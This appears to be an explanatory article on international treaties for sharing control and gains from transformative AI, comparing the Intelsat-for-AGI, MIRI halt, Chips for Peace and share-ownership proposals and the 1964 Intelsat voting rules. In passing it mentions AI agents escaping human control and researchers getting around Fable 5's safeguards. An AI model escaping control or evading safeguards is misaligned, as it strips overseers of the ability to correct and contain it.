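# How states could share power and gains from transformative AI by treaty

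## What would states share, and why would they need a treaty?

Under a treaty on sharing transformative AI, the states that lead in artificial intelligence would give other states a say in its development, a share of its proceeds, or both. Researchers have sketched several versions in recent years, but as of December 2026 no government has signed one. The reason for such a treaty is that the companies that build the most capable general-purpose systems are in a handful of countries, chiefly the United States and China. If one of these companies built a system that could do nearly any job a person can, including designing its own successor, its home government could regulate the company, take it over or decide who may buy the product. Other governments, such as Canada's or Kenya's, could only ask for access, and they would have to rely on goodwill to keep it.

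### How a technical lead could become a political one

Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) uses a similar standard. While this term is defined by AI's effects, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by ability, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful cognitive work. Papers set the bar for AGI in different places, which would matter a good deal if a treaty clause took effect on the day AGI arrived. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research group Forethought, counts a system as AGI only if it can do essentially all the economically useful tasks that people can do, and more cheaply than the relevant people at any level of expertise. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*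 (2025) sets a lower bar, requiring performance above the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. A system could meet that test well before it could do the work of every plumber and surgeon at a lower price. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, which goes beyond both definitions of AGI.

Compute and model weights come up often in discussions of sharing AI. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them and enough compute can run the model without the developer's permission.

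An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast AI progress caused by AI doing AI research. The argument for expecting one is mostly arithmetic. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. This growth has little effect on the total while AI supplies only a small share of it. If human effort starts at 100 and grows 5% a year, while AI effort starts at 1 and grows 25-fold a year, roughly as those figures imply, the total goes from 101 to 130 after one year and to about 735 after two. The paper concludes that AI would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. This assumes that the trend continues after AI matches human researchers, and that research effort keeps producing results at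 roughly the old rate. Fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, would speed up less, according to the paper.

The political worry is that the first project to go through an intelligence explosion gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could override all other states. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) argue that whoever governs the project decides the AGI's goals, and that if the explosion is large enough, AGI soon leads to superintelligence. The project might then automate almost the whole economy, build an army very quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed, or stop anyone else from building a superintelligence. They think a private company is the least likely to get this far, because its government starts with far more hard power and can step in, while a government project has no higher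 authority over it.

All of this is conjecture, as MacAskill and Hadshar say of their own examples. They also list less dramatic outcomes, including one in which bottlenecks slow progress and competitors soon catch up, which would make a sharing treaty much less urgent. Even if a more dramatic outcome is improbable, a treaty is worth considering now if the risk is large enough that a government outside the leading project would give something up to guard against it.

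### Benefit-sharing and power-sharing

The outsiders would want two kinds of sharing from the leader. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on American strategy, distinguishes them by their effect on relative power. Benefit-sharing passes on gains from AI without much changing the balance of power between giver and receiver, while power-sharing passes on control, technology or security capabilities that do change it.

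Selling a foreign government access to a model over the internet is benefit-sharing, but giving it the weights of a leading model is power-sharing. When the government buys access, the model runs on the provider's machines, and the provider can monitor the requests, filter the answers, slow the service down or switch it off. If the government has a copy of the weights, it can run the model on its own compute, remove the safeguards and build on the result, and nobody can take the copy back.

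The difference mattered in practice in June 2026. On the 12th, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, from giving any foreign national access to its two newest systems, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Kahn, 2026). Allies were not exempt, and The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) lists Canada, France, Germany, the UK, Japan and Italy among the countries affected. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. On 30 June it announced that Fable 5 was widely available again, while Mythos 5 returned only to a select group of US-based organisations with federal approval, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). The foreign customers had done nothing to cause the ban. By Anthropic's account, the trigger was a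 report from Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. A government with its own copy of the weights could have kept using the models.

Money is the standard example of a benefit, but *Sharing the AI Windfall* acknowledges that very large payments the giver can't reverse start to look like power-sharing. A yearly grant worth 1% of a country's national income pays for clinics, and the giver can stop it. A single endowment worth ten years of national income would also pay for data centres and an air force, and the giver would have no control over how the recipient spent it. Similarly, the essay classes an invitation to advise a committee as a benefit, but a seat with significant decision-making power as a share of power.

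Sharing access to AI can also shift power towards the giver if the giver can revoke that access. A country that rebuilds its tax office and hospitals around a foreign model depends on whoever can withdraw it. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, warn that if a leading state reneges, recipients who had planned on the benefits could be more vulnerable than before they accepted them. Wiaterek and Snoeij go further and expect benefit-sharing on its present course to reinforce the concentration of power in the United States and China. Since "benefit-sharing" describes only how a transfer affects the balance of power when it starts, a treaty would have to address how that balance might change over the following decade.

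### Why the leader would share, and why others would want more than benefits

Dennis and colleagues define benefit-sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or broader societal benefits by sharing compute and other resources, access to models, or money. They find three motives behind calls for it.

One possible gain to share is growth in poorer countries. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and at the current rate of improvement about 590 million still will in 2030. AI could help, but it could also hurt countries whose main advantage is cheap labour, since automation erodes that advantage and sends the income to the owners of AI capital, who mostly live elsewhere. Markets can spread ordinary AI products without a treaty, and Dennis and colleagues note that by January 2025 ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were already available in most countries.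 Markets are less reliable for the most capable models because the seller's government may decide who can buy them, as June 2026 showed.

Another motive is technological self-determination, a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values and interests. Cheap access to someone else's model does little to build this capacity and may weaken it. Compute, training and local expertise help more, but they are also what a leading state is most nervous about exporting.

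The remaining motive is the leading state's geopolitical self-interest. It can make benefits conditional on safety standards, win partners for its export controls, or strengthen defences that protect everyone. The United States already shares satellite-tracking data with China, among others, because a collision in orbit harms both countries. The motives for sharing conflict. A strategist in Washington or Beijing would value conditions precisely because they let a leading state pressure recipients, which is the chief objection to them for anyone who cares about self-determination.

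Sharing might also calm a race. Dennis and colleagues argue that a state which trusts the leader's promise may gain more from accepting a share than from a risky race of its own. In an invented example, winning is worth 100 to a trailing state, losing is worth 0, the chance of winning is 10% and racing costs 5. Racing is then worth 0.10 × 100 − 5 = 5, so a share worth 6 is the better deal. If the state thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that the leader will keep its promise, the promised share has to exceed 20. And if the leader shares technology that raises the trailing state's chance of winning to 30%, racing becomes worth 25, which makes it more tempting than before. Dennis and colleagues report that some formal models of AI competition point to the same danger.

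The example assumes that losing is worth zero, which a frightened government would be the first to dispute. Suppose instead that the loser faces domination, which the trailing state values at −1,000. The state is certain to lose if it gives up and has a 90% chance of losing if it races. Racing is now worth 10 − 900 − 5 = −895, while giving up is worth −1,000 plus whatever the leader pays. The payment would have to exceed 105, which is more than the entire prize for winning. But if the treaty could cut the harm of losing from 1,000 to 10, say by giving the trailing state real control over how the leader uses its systems, a payment of just over 6 would be enough.

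A separate reason to share power is that a state that fears domination would need very large ordinary benefits to make up for a lack of control. *Sharing the AI Windfall* gives China as an example. If the United States wanted China to stop its most advanced AI development, China might fear that the United States would later break the deal and keep the technology, leaving China with little in return. If tensions were high enough, China might prefer to attack American data centres first. MacAskill and Hadshar likewise expect countries to consider stealing model weights, cutting corners on safety or launching strikes if they see a world government forming without them. A state with some control would have less reason to do any of these things.

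Friendly states also have a reason to want control: to keep any single government, including the leading state's, from using the technology to set up a dictatorship. In a very simplified model, MacAskill and Hadshar give each democratic leader a 20% chance of having authoritarian impulses. If one leader controls the project, the risk is 20%. If four would have to act together, it is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. This assumes that the four leaders' impulses are independent. Allies who face the same crisis can turn authoritarian together, so the real figure would be higher, though still lower than with one leader in charge.

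### Why the question arises now

Nobody has built AGI by the strict definition as of December 2026, but governments now treat leading models as strategic goods. Earlier in the year, Anthropic warned that Mythos was good at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit. President Trump then signed an executive order that set up a nominally voluntary framework for vetting the most advanced systems for up to 30 days before release. In late June, the administration asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers, and OpenAI did so for a time. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

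Two days after the June order, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that "nobody has done anything wrong" but that it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify" (Gillies 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney says US AI restrictions underscore risks*). That same week, the leaders of the G7, the group of large industrial democracies, had a private lunch with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who called for a US-led alliance to write common rules for AI. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin 2026) reports that no binding outcome followed.

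The United States has a small lead over China in AI. In June 2026, Matthew Ferren cited estimates in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War* that China's leading models were three to eight months behind. A rival can tolerate that gap at today's pace of research, but if research ran ten times faster, the same months would hold as much progress as two and a half to nearly seven years do now. The gap could become impossible to close during an intelligence explosion, and neither side can be sure in advance who will be ahead when one starts.

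### What a treaty would have to settle

Anyone drafting such a treaty has to decide who belongs, who votes, who gets what, when the deal takes effect and what holds the parties to it. These choices constrain one another. A small club of allies can agree faster, but it leaves out more states with a motive to steal or sabotage its AI, so it has to offer outsiders more. Voting rules also affect who will join, because the leading state is unlikely to accept being overruled on everything, while the others gain little unless they can overrule it on some matters.

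How to divide the gains depends on the purpose of sharing them. Dividing them by investment rewards countries that are already rich, while dividing them by population does more for growth in poor countries but less to attract the states whose money or chips the project needs. Timing matters because states have a reason to make a deal while they don't know who will win. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* sketches a future in which the United States and China agree to share at least some later resources while both are unsure who might dominate. Enforcement may be the hardest of the five, because the state with the most to share is also the one that advanced AI would make most able to abandon the agreement.

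## What kinds of arrangement have been proposed?

The published designs differ most over who would build the AI. In one, several governments own a joint project. In another, the United States and China stop the most dangerous development altogether. Two more leave development to companies and share some of the gains, one through a coalition with common safety rules and the other by letting foreigners buy shares. A fifth leaves AI development alone and covers only resources that AI would make valuable later.

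### A joint project

William MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", published with Forethought in January 2026, is the most detailed plan for a joint project, a single AI development effort that several governments own and oversee. MacAskill named it after Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global communications satellite network.

MacAskill wants the project to have a monopoly on AGI, at least for a short time. A developer with no close competitor could slow down during an intelligence explosion, and he thinks even a pause of a few months could be hugely valuable. It could also hold back the most dangerous uses of AI, and it would find the model weights easier to guard. His other main aim is to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence.

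The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as would happen otherwise. Members would ban runs that use more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips carry out, unless the project approved them and checked that the model wasn't gaining the ability to automate AI research. MacAskill accepts that bigger runs would bring AGI sooner, but he would "gladly trade" that for a developer with more control over the pace, including the ability to stop and start. Governments would have to start soon, because on current trends the largest run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and he doubts that they would spend ten times that on one project.

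Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes an international project in which the United States would hold just over half of the votes. It could decide most matters alone but would need other founding members to agree on major ones, such as the AI's goals and when to release model weights. The reasoning is that other countries get most of the benefits of an international project if they have real influence over a fairly small number of decisions, while day-to-day American control makes the project faster and more acceptable to the US government. Countries that stayed out but stopped training the most capable models of the day would get cheap access to the project's AI, some equity and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that neither joined nor stopped would lose all AI-related trade.

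MacAskill compares this plan with three alternatives. A US-only government project would have less bureaucracy and fewer people to protect from spies. The joint project would put more limits on any one leader and would be more likely to produce a formal deal on benefits. It might also have a larger lead because its members would pool their resources, and this would leave more time to pause.

The case against regulated private companies is less clear. MacAskill thinks they would innovate more and carry less risk that someone abuses centralised power, but that a joint project would reduce racing and probably have better security. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) adds that corporate governance was not designed to control political power, so a chief executive whose company had AGI might outwit or ignore the board. It also predicts that the government would soon step in, which would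 lead to a government project anyway, but a hasty one without foreign partners. The American restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI in mid-2026 make this prediction more plausible, although deciding who may use a company's model is a much smaller step than taking over the company.

A project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, which would lower the risk of a race or a war. But MacAskill thinks it is much less feasible. It would also require more concessions to authoritarian countries, and the Security Council could block it. Forethought argues that moving from one ruler to a coalition representing a hundred million people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while moving from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one more. This is persuasive if every tenfold increase matters equally, but if every person matters equally,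 the last step is by far the largest, since it gives a say to more than seven billion people who would otherwise have none.

The same note cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of military rule or government by a strong leader, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a joint project. The gap gives some support to the fear that a global project would be more prone to authoritarianism, but the survey measured citizens' stated views, which governments don't always act on.

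The monopoly is also the plan's greatest danger. It would remove competitors that could check the project, and the governments supervising the project would also profit from it. MacAskill lists concentrated power among his main doubts, along with bureaucracy, bad decisions and how unusual the arrangement would be. He answers that the other founding members would constrain the United States more than a national project would. That is a good reply to someone who expects a national project, but a much weaker one to someone who expects several regulated companies to compete. MacAskill himself has become somewhat more sympathetic to the company-led alternative. In a footnote to *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026), another copy of the proposal, he writes that he has become more hesitant since the first draft. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion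 would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend.

A monopoly also has to last long enough to be useful. A reader of MacAskill and Hadshar's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) objected that no multilateral project could keep the technology from spreading, and that this alone might defeat the case for one. The reply was that the issue is important, but some spread might be good because it would make power less concentrated. That may be true, but it is in tension with the plan's reliance on a monopoly to gain time.

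### An agreement to halt dangerous development

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, wants governments to prevent superintelligence instead of building it together. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a full draft treaty for this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think AI developers are not on track to solve alignment in time and that the result would plausibly be human extinction. The treaty would halt work towards superintelligence until researchers could build it safely, which might take decades.

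Under this treaty nobody would develop more capable general-purpose AI. The parties would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of the level at which MacAskill's project would start to require approval, and inspectors would monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move it to a monitored facility. At full speed, about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, the largest unmonitored cluster would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

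Limits on hardware alone wouldn't be enough. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run at the legal limit would achieve as much after six years as a run 729 times larger would at the start. The treaty would therefore also ban research that makes training much more efficient or moves general-purpose AI towards superintelligence.

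People could go on using the AI that already exists. Companies could run current models on monitored chips, and the treaty would allow specialised systems such as self-driving cars and medical tools. A few of these might exceed the training limit with permission. A hospital could expect better software for reading scans, but a law firm that used a general-purpose assistant would mostly have to keep its current one.

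The United States and China would govern the agreement together, and each could veto the other's proposals. This would give Beijing a direct say over American AI development, more power than any other design would give a rival. Other countries would have much less power. Even a monitored training run in France would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and France would get a seat on the governing council only if Washington and Beijing agreed to expand it.

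The draft contains very little about gains. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) covers all fifteen articles, none of which sets a formula for dividing money, compute or equity. In the preamble, the parties merely seek "to preserve access to the benefits of artificial intelligence systems". Article I has more practical force, because it allows only parties to own or run AI chips that would be dangerous without supervision. A country that refused to join might get no advanced chips at all. Members could keep using AI but would still have to pay for whatever they used, so a country such as Kenya could sign and still be unable to afford a data centre.

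Scher and colleagues modelled their preamble on that of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which affirms that peaceful nuclear technology should be available to all parties. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, one of them described access to nuclear power as compensation for countries that went without nuclear weapons. A halt would arguably leave less to compensate for, since the leading states would also give up superintelligence, whereas the nuclear powers kept their bombs. However, American and Chinese companies would keep their existing models and the income from them. The halt would stop their lead from growing, but other countries would have no way to catch up.

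The biggest gap is what happens after the halt. One condition that Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting it is the creation of "a globally-monitored AI development project", but they don't say who would own this project or receive its profits. Most of the gains from transformative AI would come after the halt, so the treaty would postpone the problem of sharing them. Governments might negotiate more calmly during a long halt than during a race, but smaller states would enter the talks with two countries already in charge of the rules.

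Critics object that no leader would agree to halt, because countries that refused would overtake those that stopped. MIRI replies that the treaty could work without every country joining, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could deter and detect projects elsewhere. This is reasonable as long as chip production stays concentrated and both leading states want the treaty to succeed. Scher and colleagues concede that neither state was worried enough in mid-2025. They believe leaders would act if they understood the risk, and suggest starting with smaller steps, such as sharing information about large training runs. They say their proposal would be sufficient if governments adopted it at that time, but warn that further advances could weaken it. After another year of better algorithms, negotiators would probably need lower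 thresholds than the draft's.

### Benefits in exchange for safety rules

Under a halt to AI development, every country gives up most of the gains from better AI. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes letting development continue and using some of the gains to pay for safety. The title refers to "Atoms for Peace", a 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower promised to promote peaceful uses of nuclear technology while limiting its dangers.

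In this design, companies would go on building AI, and each member government would regulate its own companies to a common standard that covers only catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or AI agents that escape human control. Countries that stood to gain most from AI would have to contribute to programmes for the others. Members would also work together to keep high-risk AI, and the chips and cloud computing needed to build it, away from countries outside the agreement.

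This last commitment gives the coalition its bargaining power. In 2024 the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe supplied more than 90% of the value of the semiconductor supply chain. The Dutch company ASML was the only one that could make the lithography machines needed for advanced AI chips. A government that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut it off from the best hardware and software.

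An international body would publish the safety standards, but O'Keefe doubts that states would trust it to regulate their companies directly. National governments would apply the standards, and inspectors and other members would check that they did. Poorer members would therefore have some influence over the rules but almost none over the technology. If an American company's new model met the standard, Kenya couldn't block its release, even if Kenya expected the model to put half of its call-centre workers out of a job.

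This design offers a wider range of benefits than the others. Members could choose among subsidised access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity to run them, training for local experts and cash. O'Keefe wants the likely recipients to lead in defining these benefits from the start. One reason is that some people in poorer countries feel that earlier schemes, such as the nuclear programmes of the International Atomic Energy Agency, fell short of their promises. Another is competition from China, which offers technology with fewer conditions and has since proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. He doesn't suggest how much anyone should pay or receive.

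A recipient might also take the benefits and leave, as O'Keefe points out. Suppose a member receives 10,000 chips for a data centre in its own capital. If it quits the agreement, it still has the chips and can train whatever it likes. The coalition could instead let the member use 10,000 chips in another country, and switch them off if it quit. But the host country could then also switch them off when the member had done nothing wrong, which is roughly what happened to Anthropic's foreign customers in June 2026. O'Keefe answers that benefits must both empower the recipient and be robust to its defection. He hopes that mechanisms built into the chips might block dangerous uses, but admits that nobody knows how well they would withstand a determined government. The objection still applies to any benefit that a country could keep and use on its own.

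The plan has two other weak points. O'Keefe expects it to work best if private companies do most of the development and governments regulate them in good faith. A government that treats AI as a strategic asset, as the United States now does, may regulate its own projects leniently. The coalition also depends on its control of chips. O'Keefe writes that the plan would be much weaker if China built an independent chip industry and was not admitted to the coalition.

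Soon afterwards, in its last days, the Biden administration published the "AI diffusion rule", which resembled the export-control part of this plan. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the rule divided countries into three groups and placed almost no restrictions on a small set of close allies. By early May 2025, a week before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration had signalled that it would repeal it. A country that had changed its policies in the hope of better treatment would have had no say in the repeal, because the United States had promised it nothing. Under a treaty, such a reversal would at least be a breach of an agreement.

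### Shares in AI companies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that governments could negotiate a new international project in time. His paper *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes instead that people and governments around the world invest in the companies that build AGI. There could be one company or several, probably in the United States. Boards and shareholders would run them, and the host government would regulate them and could stop a dangerous product. The model needs no treaty, and Bostrom notes that it is close to what exists already, since foreigners can buy shares in companies such as Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind.

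Only people with money to invest would receive anything directly. Bostrom replies that the realistic alternatives are worse, citing the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything). If the United States nationalised AGI and gave every American an equal stake, the global coefficient would be about 0.96, because 95.8% of people would have nothing. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership. The comparison favours his model only if AGI shares spread as widely as shares in general do. If founders and early investors kept most of them, the figure would be higher. Even at 0.90, most people would own next to nothing, so poor countries would depend on governments or charities to buy shares for them.

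Shares might also carry very unequal numbers of votes. In Bostrom's illustration, every share earns the same profit, but a class A share has one vote, a class B share has 10 and a class C share has 1,000. Anyone in the world might be able to buy class A, while classes B and C could be limited to citizens of countries that accept common AI rules, with class C going to founders and other key parties. Suppose 90% of the shares are class A, 9% are class B and 1% are class C. For every 100 shares there are 90 + 90 + 1,000 = 1,180 votes. Class A holders then receive 90% of the profits but cast under 8% of the votes, while class C holders receive 1% of the profits but cast about 85% of the votes.

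For a foreign government, the main worry is that the United States might take the company once it becomes valuable enough. Bostrom argues that shares protect against this better than a treaty would. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires due process and just compensation when the government takes private property, and foreign shareholders can sue under it in American courts. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law, and the other country then has no remedy in those courts. He also notes that the United States promised Britain "full cooperation" on atomic energy during the Second World War and then ended it by law in 1946, although that promise was never a ratified treaty.

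This protection covers shares without votes too, because they are still property. If a government seizes an AI company worth $10 trillion, a foreign fund that owns 5% of it can claim $500 billion whether or not its shares carry votes. But if the company is worth $100 trillion two years later, after an intelligence explosion, the fund has missed out on another $4.5 trillion. It has also lost any influence it had. Compensation can take a very long time as well. The United States seized the Black Hills from the Sioux in 1876–77 in violation of a treaty. The Supreme Court awarded the Sioux about $100 million in 1980, but they have refused the money because they want the land.

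A government can also take most of a company's value without seizing its shares. If the company earns $1 trillion a year, the fund's 5% comes to $50 billion, and a special tax of 90% would cut this to $5 billion. The government could also ban exports, which would leave the fund's home country unable to use an AI it had helped pay for. In a national security crisis, emergency laws allow the US government to freeze foreign-owned assets, though courts have often reviewed such measures afterwards. Bostrom acknowledges that investors may reasonably fear "de facto expropriation" of this kind.

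Voting rights would help foreign shareholders a little, because they could elect directors who would fight a tax in court or move some of the company's assets abroad in time. But the US government can restrict foreign investors' voting rights when it reviews their purchases, and shareholders can't vote down an act of Congress. Votes are more useful against the company's other owners, who might issue new shares to themselves or spend the profits on projects that the foreign investors don't want. Shares without votes give foreign holders a fairly strong claim to compensation after an open seizure, but weak protection against taxes and export bans, and no say over the AI itself. They are a way to share the benefits of AI, but a state that fears domination would want more.

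Bostrom suggests several extra safeguards against expropriation. American politicians and business leaders who owned shares would have a personal reason to oppose it. The company could keep data centres and model weights in several countries. It could also give a group of countries cryptographic keys, so that its American data centres would shut down if enough of those countries withdrew their approval. The last two safeguards would make expropriation much harder by giving foreign governments physical control over the technology. The United States would then be sharing power, so it would have the same reasons to refuse as with a joint project.

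The computer engineer Wei Dai objected on moral grounds that the model would legitimise a huge windfall for founders and early investors who had increased the risk of catastrophe. He had turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, to avoid adding to that risk. Bostrom replied that there should be a presumption against confiscating the gains of people who invested under the existing rules, but that governments could still raise taxes at the top, for example by an extra 10% on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion. This is a fair answer to Dai, but it makes the foreign investor's position less secure. A tax near 100% would be incompatible with the model, but Bostrom sees plenty of room below that, so an investor can't know in advance how much of the profit will be left.

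### How the designs compare

The remaining proposal is a pact among the great powers to divide resources that become valuable only after AGI, such as those in space. Its appeal depends mostly on whether they sign before they know who will win the AGI race. The table shows what each design would share and whether it needs a treaty.

| Design | Power | Benefits | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Founding members share major decisions | Profits for investors; access, trade and some equity for outsiders that comply | Needed |
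| MIRI's halt | The United States and China share control; others get little | Continued use of existing AI for members, with no payments | Needed |
| Chips for Peace | Members have some say over safety standards | AI access, computing capacity, training or cash | Needed for the full plan; joint export controls could start without one |
| Open Global Investment | None without voting shares, and limited influence with them | Profits for those who buy shares | Not needed, but could add protection |
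| Great-power resource pact | Depends on whether the resources affect military strength | A share of later resources | Needed |

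## Have states shared control of a strategic technology before?

Governments have tried several times since 1945 to share control of a strategic technology or resource. Intelsat is the closest precedent for a joint AI project, because the United States was far ahead in satellites and took on partners anyway. The other attempts had more mixed results, but they dealt with problems Intelsat never faced: a weapon one side already had, a resource nobody owned, and rivals working inside one organisation.

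### Why the United States shared its satellites

When talks on a global satellite network began, only the United States had built and launched communications satellites, and it also had the money to build a network. Comsat, the private company Congress created in 1962 to set up the system, raised $200 million in its first share sale. It ordered the first satellite before any foreign government signed an agreement. According to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, other countries put no substantial pressure on Washington to share. The US government committed itself to an international system before working out the details.

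The Cold War was much of the reason. In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. They suggested a moon landing and a global satellite network. The network was likely to bring a quicker victory, since the United States already led in the field, and it would carry American news and television to newly independent countries that might otherwise align with Moscow. Grosselin, writing in the *Space Force Journal*, argues that three successive administrations put this kind of collaboration ahead of short-term profit.

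The government also disliked the likely alternative, a monopoly owned by the telephone company AT&T. Most international calls ran between the United States and Europe, so AT&T had little commercial reason to serve anyone else. It was working on medium-altitude satellites, which move across the sky and need expensive ground stations to track them. A satellite in geosynchronous orbit keeps pace with the Earth's rotation, so it needs only a much simpler station, which a poor country could more easily afford. AT&T's design was closer to ready, but Intelsat gave the government a way to get the geosynchronous system it preferred. A joint AI project might similarly let governments steer development towards safer or more widely useful systems.

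The United States had the technology to launch the satellites alone, but it needed other countries' consent to run a global telephone service. An international body allocated radio frequencies, with one vote per country, and a call from New York to Rome required a ground station in Italy. An AI company depends less on this sort of consent, because it can sell a model to Italian customers over the internet without building anything in Italy.

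American officials wanted a quick deal on good terms, so they kept the talks small. Within a month of the 1962 law, they had decided to leave out the United Nations and the developing countries, which they expected to demand one vote per country. The developing countries therefore had no part in writing the rules, although they were the countries the United States most hoped to impress. Comsat wanted to deal with each European government separately, but the Europeans wrote in March 1964 that they were "determined to negotiate in common". The United States insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight to the Europeans.

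The United States left talks with the Soviet Union until last. Records published by the US State Department show that its legal adviser, Abram Chayes, recommended waiting until June 1964, when he expected the European negotiations to be far enough along to make the risks of Soviet participation "minimal". At the talks in Geneva, the Soviet delegation complained that the plan based American majority control on telephone traffic and gave little weight to television. The Americans replied that the pioneer of the technology would inevitably have the main influence in the early years. The Soviet Union stayed out and later set up its own network, Intersputnik, which remained small. The Soviet absence did little harm because the country was behind in the technology and most of its long-distance calls were domestic, but neither condition holds for China and AI.

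### The 1964 agreement

The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964), written for a meeting in Rome that February, sets out the bargain that followed. It judged that American bargaining power "may well be at its peak" in the system's first years, while the United States had a monopoly on launch rockets and satellite technology. The Europeans could do little about this advantage at first, so they would mainly want to stop it from lasting. The paper predicted that they would ask for assurances about the permanent organisation in return for letting Comsat manage the temporary one.

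That August the governments signed an interim agreement along these lines, the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (published in the UK Treaty Series in 1966). Each member's quota, based on its expected use of the system, set its share of the costs, its share of the satellites and its number of votes. The annex gives the United States 61%, fifteen European states a combined 30.5%, and Canada, Australia and Japan a combined 8.5%.

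Newcomers could take up to 17% of the total, and everyone else's quota would shrink in proportion. If newcomers took all of it, the American share would fall from 61% to about 50.6% (61 × 0.83), still a majority. MacAskill and Hadshar give an opening share of 60.1% and a floor of 50.5%, which are inconsistent because 60.1% would fall to 49.9%. The quotas in the annex add up to exactly 100% with 61.0 for the United States, so 60.1 is probably 61.0 with two digits swapped. The difference matters because ordinary questions needed only a simple majority of votes, and the drafters had made sure that the United States would always have one.

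The United States needed other members' votes to decide fourteen important matters. A proposal on any of them passed only if its supporters had at least 12.5 more votes than the largest member had. Under the opening quotas, the United States had 61 votes and the other members had 39 between them, so a proposal needed 73.5 votes and could not pass without the United States. Canada, Australia and Japan could supply only 8.5 of the extra 12.5 votes, so the United States also needed the support of at least one European government.

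Blocking a proposal took more than 26.5 of the 39 non-American votes. Britain, France and West Germany had 20.6 between them, so they could stop a contract they disliked only if most of the smaller European members joined them.

Even then, the European members could only delay some decisions. If the members hadn't agreed after 60 days, the requirement fell from 12.5 votes to 8.5 for certain decisions about building the first global system, including the type of satellite, budgets, contracts and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 votes, so with their support the United States could go ahead over the objections of every European member. It still needed 12.5 votes on prices, the quotas of new members and recommendations to amend the rules for investors, so the European members could block those decisions together.

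The balance was less stable than it looks because quotas shrank as new members joined, while the thresholds stayed at 12.5 and 8.5 votes. If newcomers had taken their full 17%, Canada, Australia and Japan would together have had about 7.1 votes, and the United States would also have needed support from a newcomer or a European state. To keep the same countries in the deciding position, a drafter of an AI treaty could define the threshold as a share of the votes held by everyone except the largest member.

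In practice the members made most decisions unanimously, but the voting rules could still have influenced what they agreed to. A French delegate who knew that the United States could win after 60 days had a good reason to settle before then, and an American delegate who knew that the first vote required European support had a reason to offer concessions.

Intelsat's weighted voting partly benefited Western Europe, giving it more influence than most of the world, and Britain looked to the International Monetary Fund as a model (Slotten 2015, *International Governance, Organizational Standards, and the First Global Satellite Communication System*). Intelsat is therefore better evidence that rich allies will accept unequal votes than that all states will.

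### What Intelsat shared and what it didn't

Members received a return on their investment and satellite service. They could also use inventions made under Intelsat's contracts for free, but only to build and run Intelsat's own system. Intelsat was to award contracts to the best supplier at the best price. The managers would favour companies from member countries only if bids were comparable, and then roughly in proportion to the members' quotas. This kept Intelsat from having to buy a worse satellite because a member had paid for a share of the work, but it also allowed most of the early business to go to American firms.

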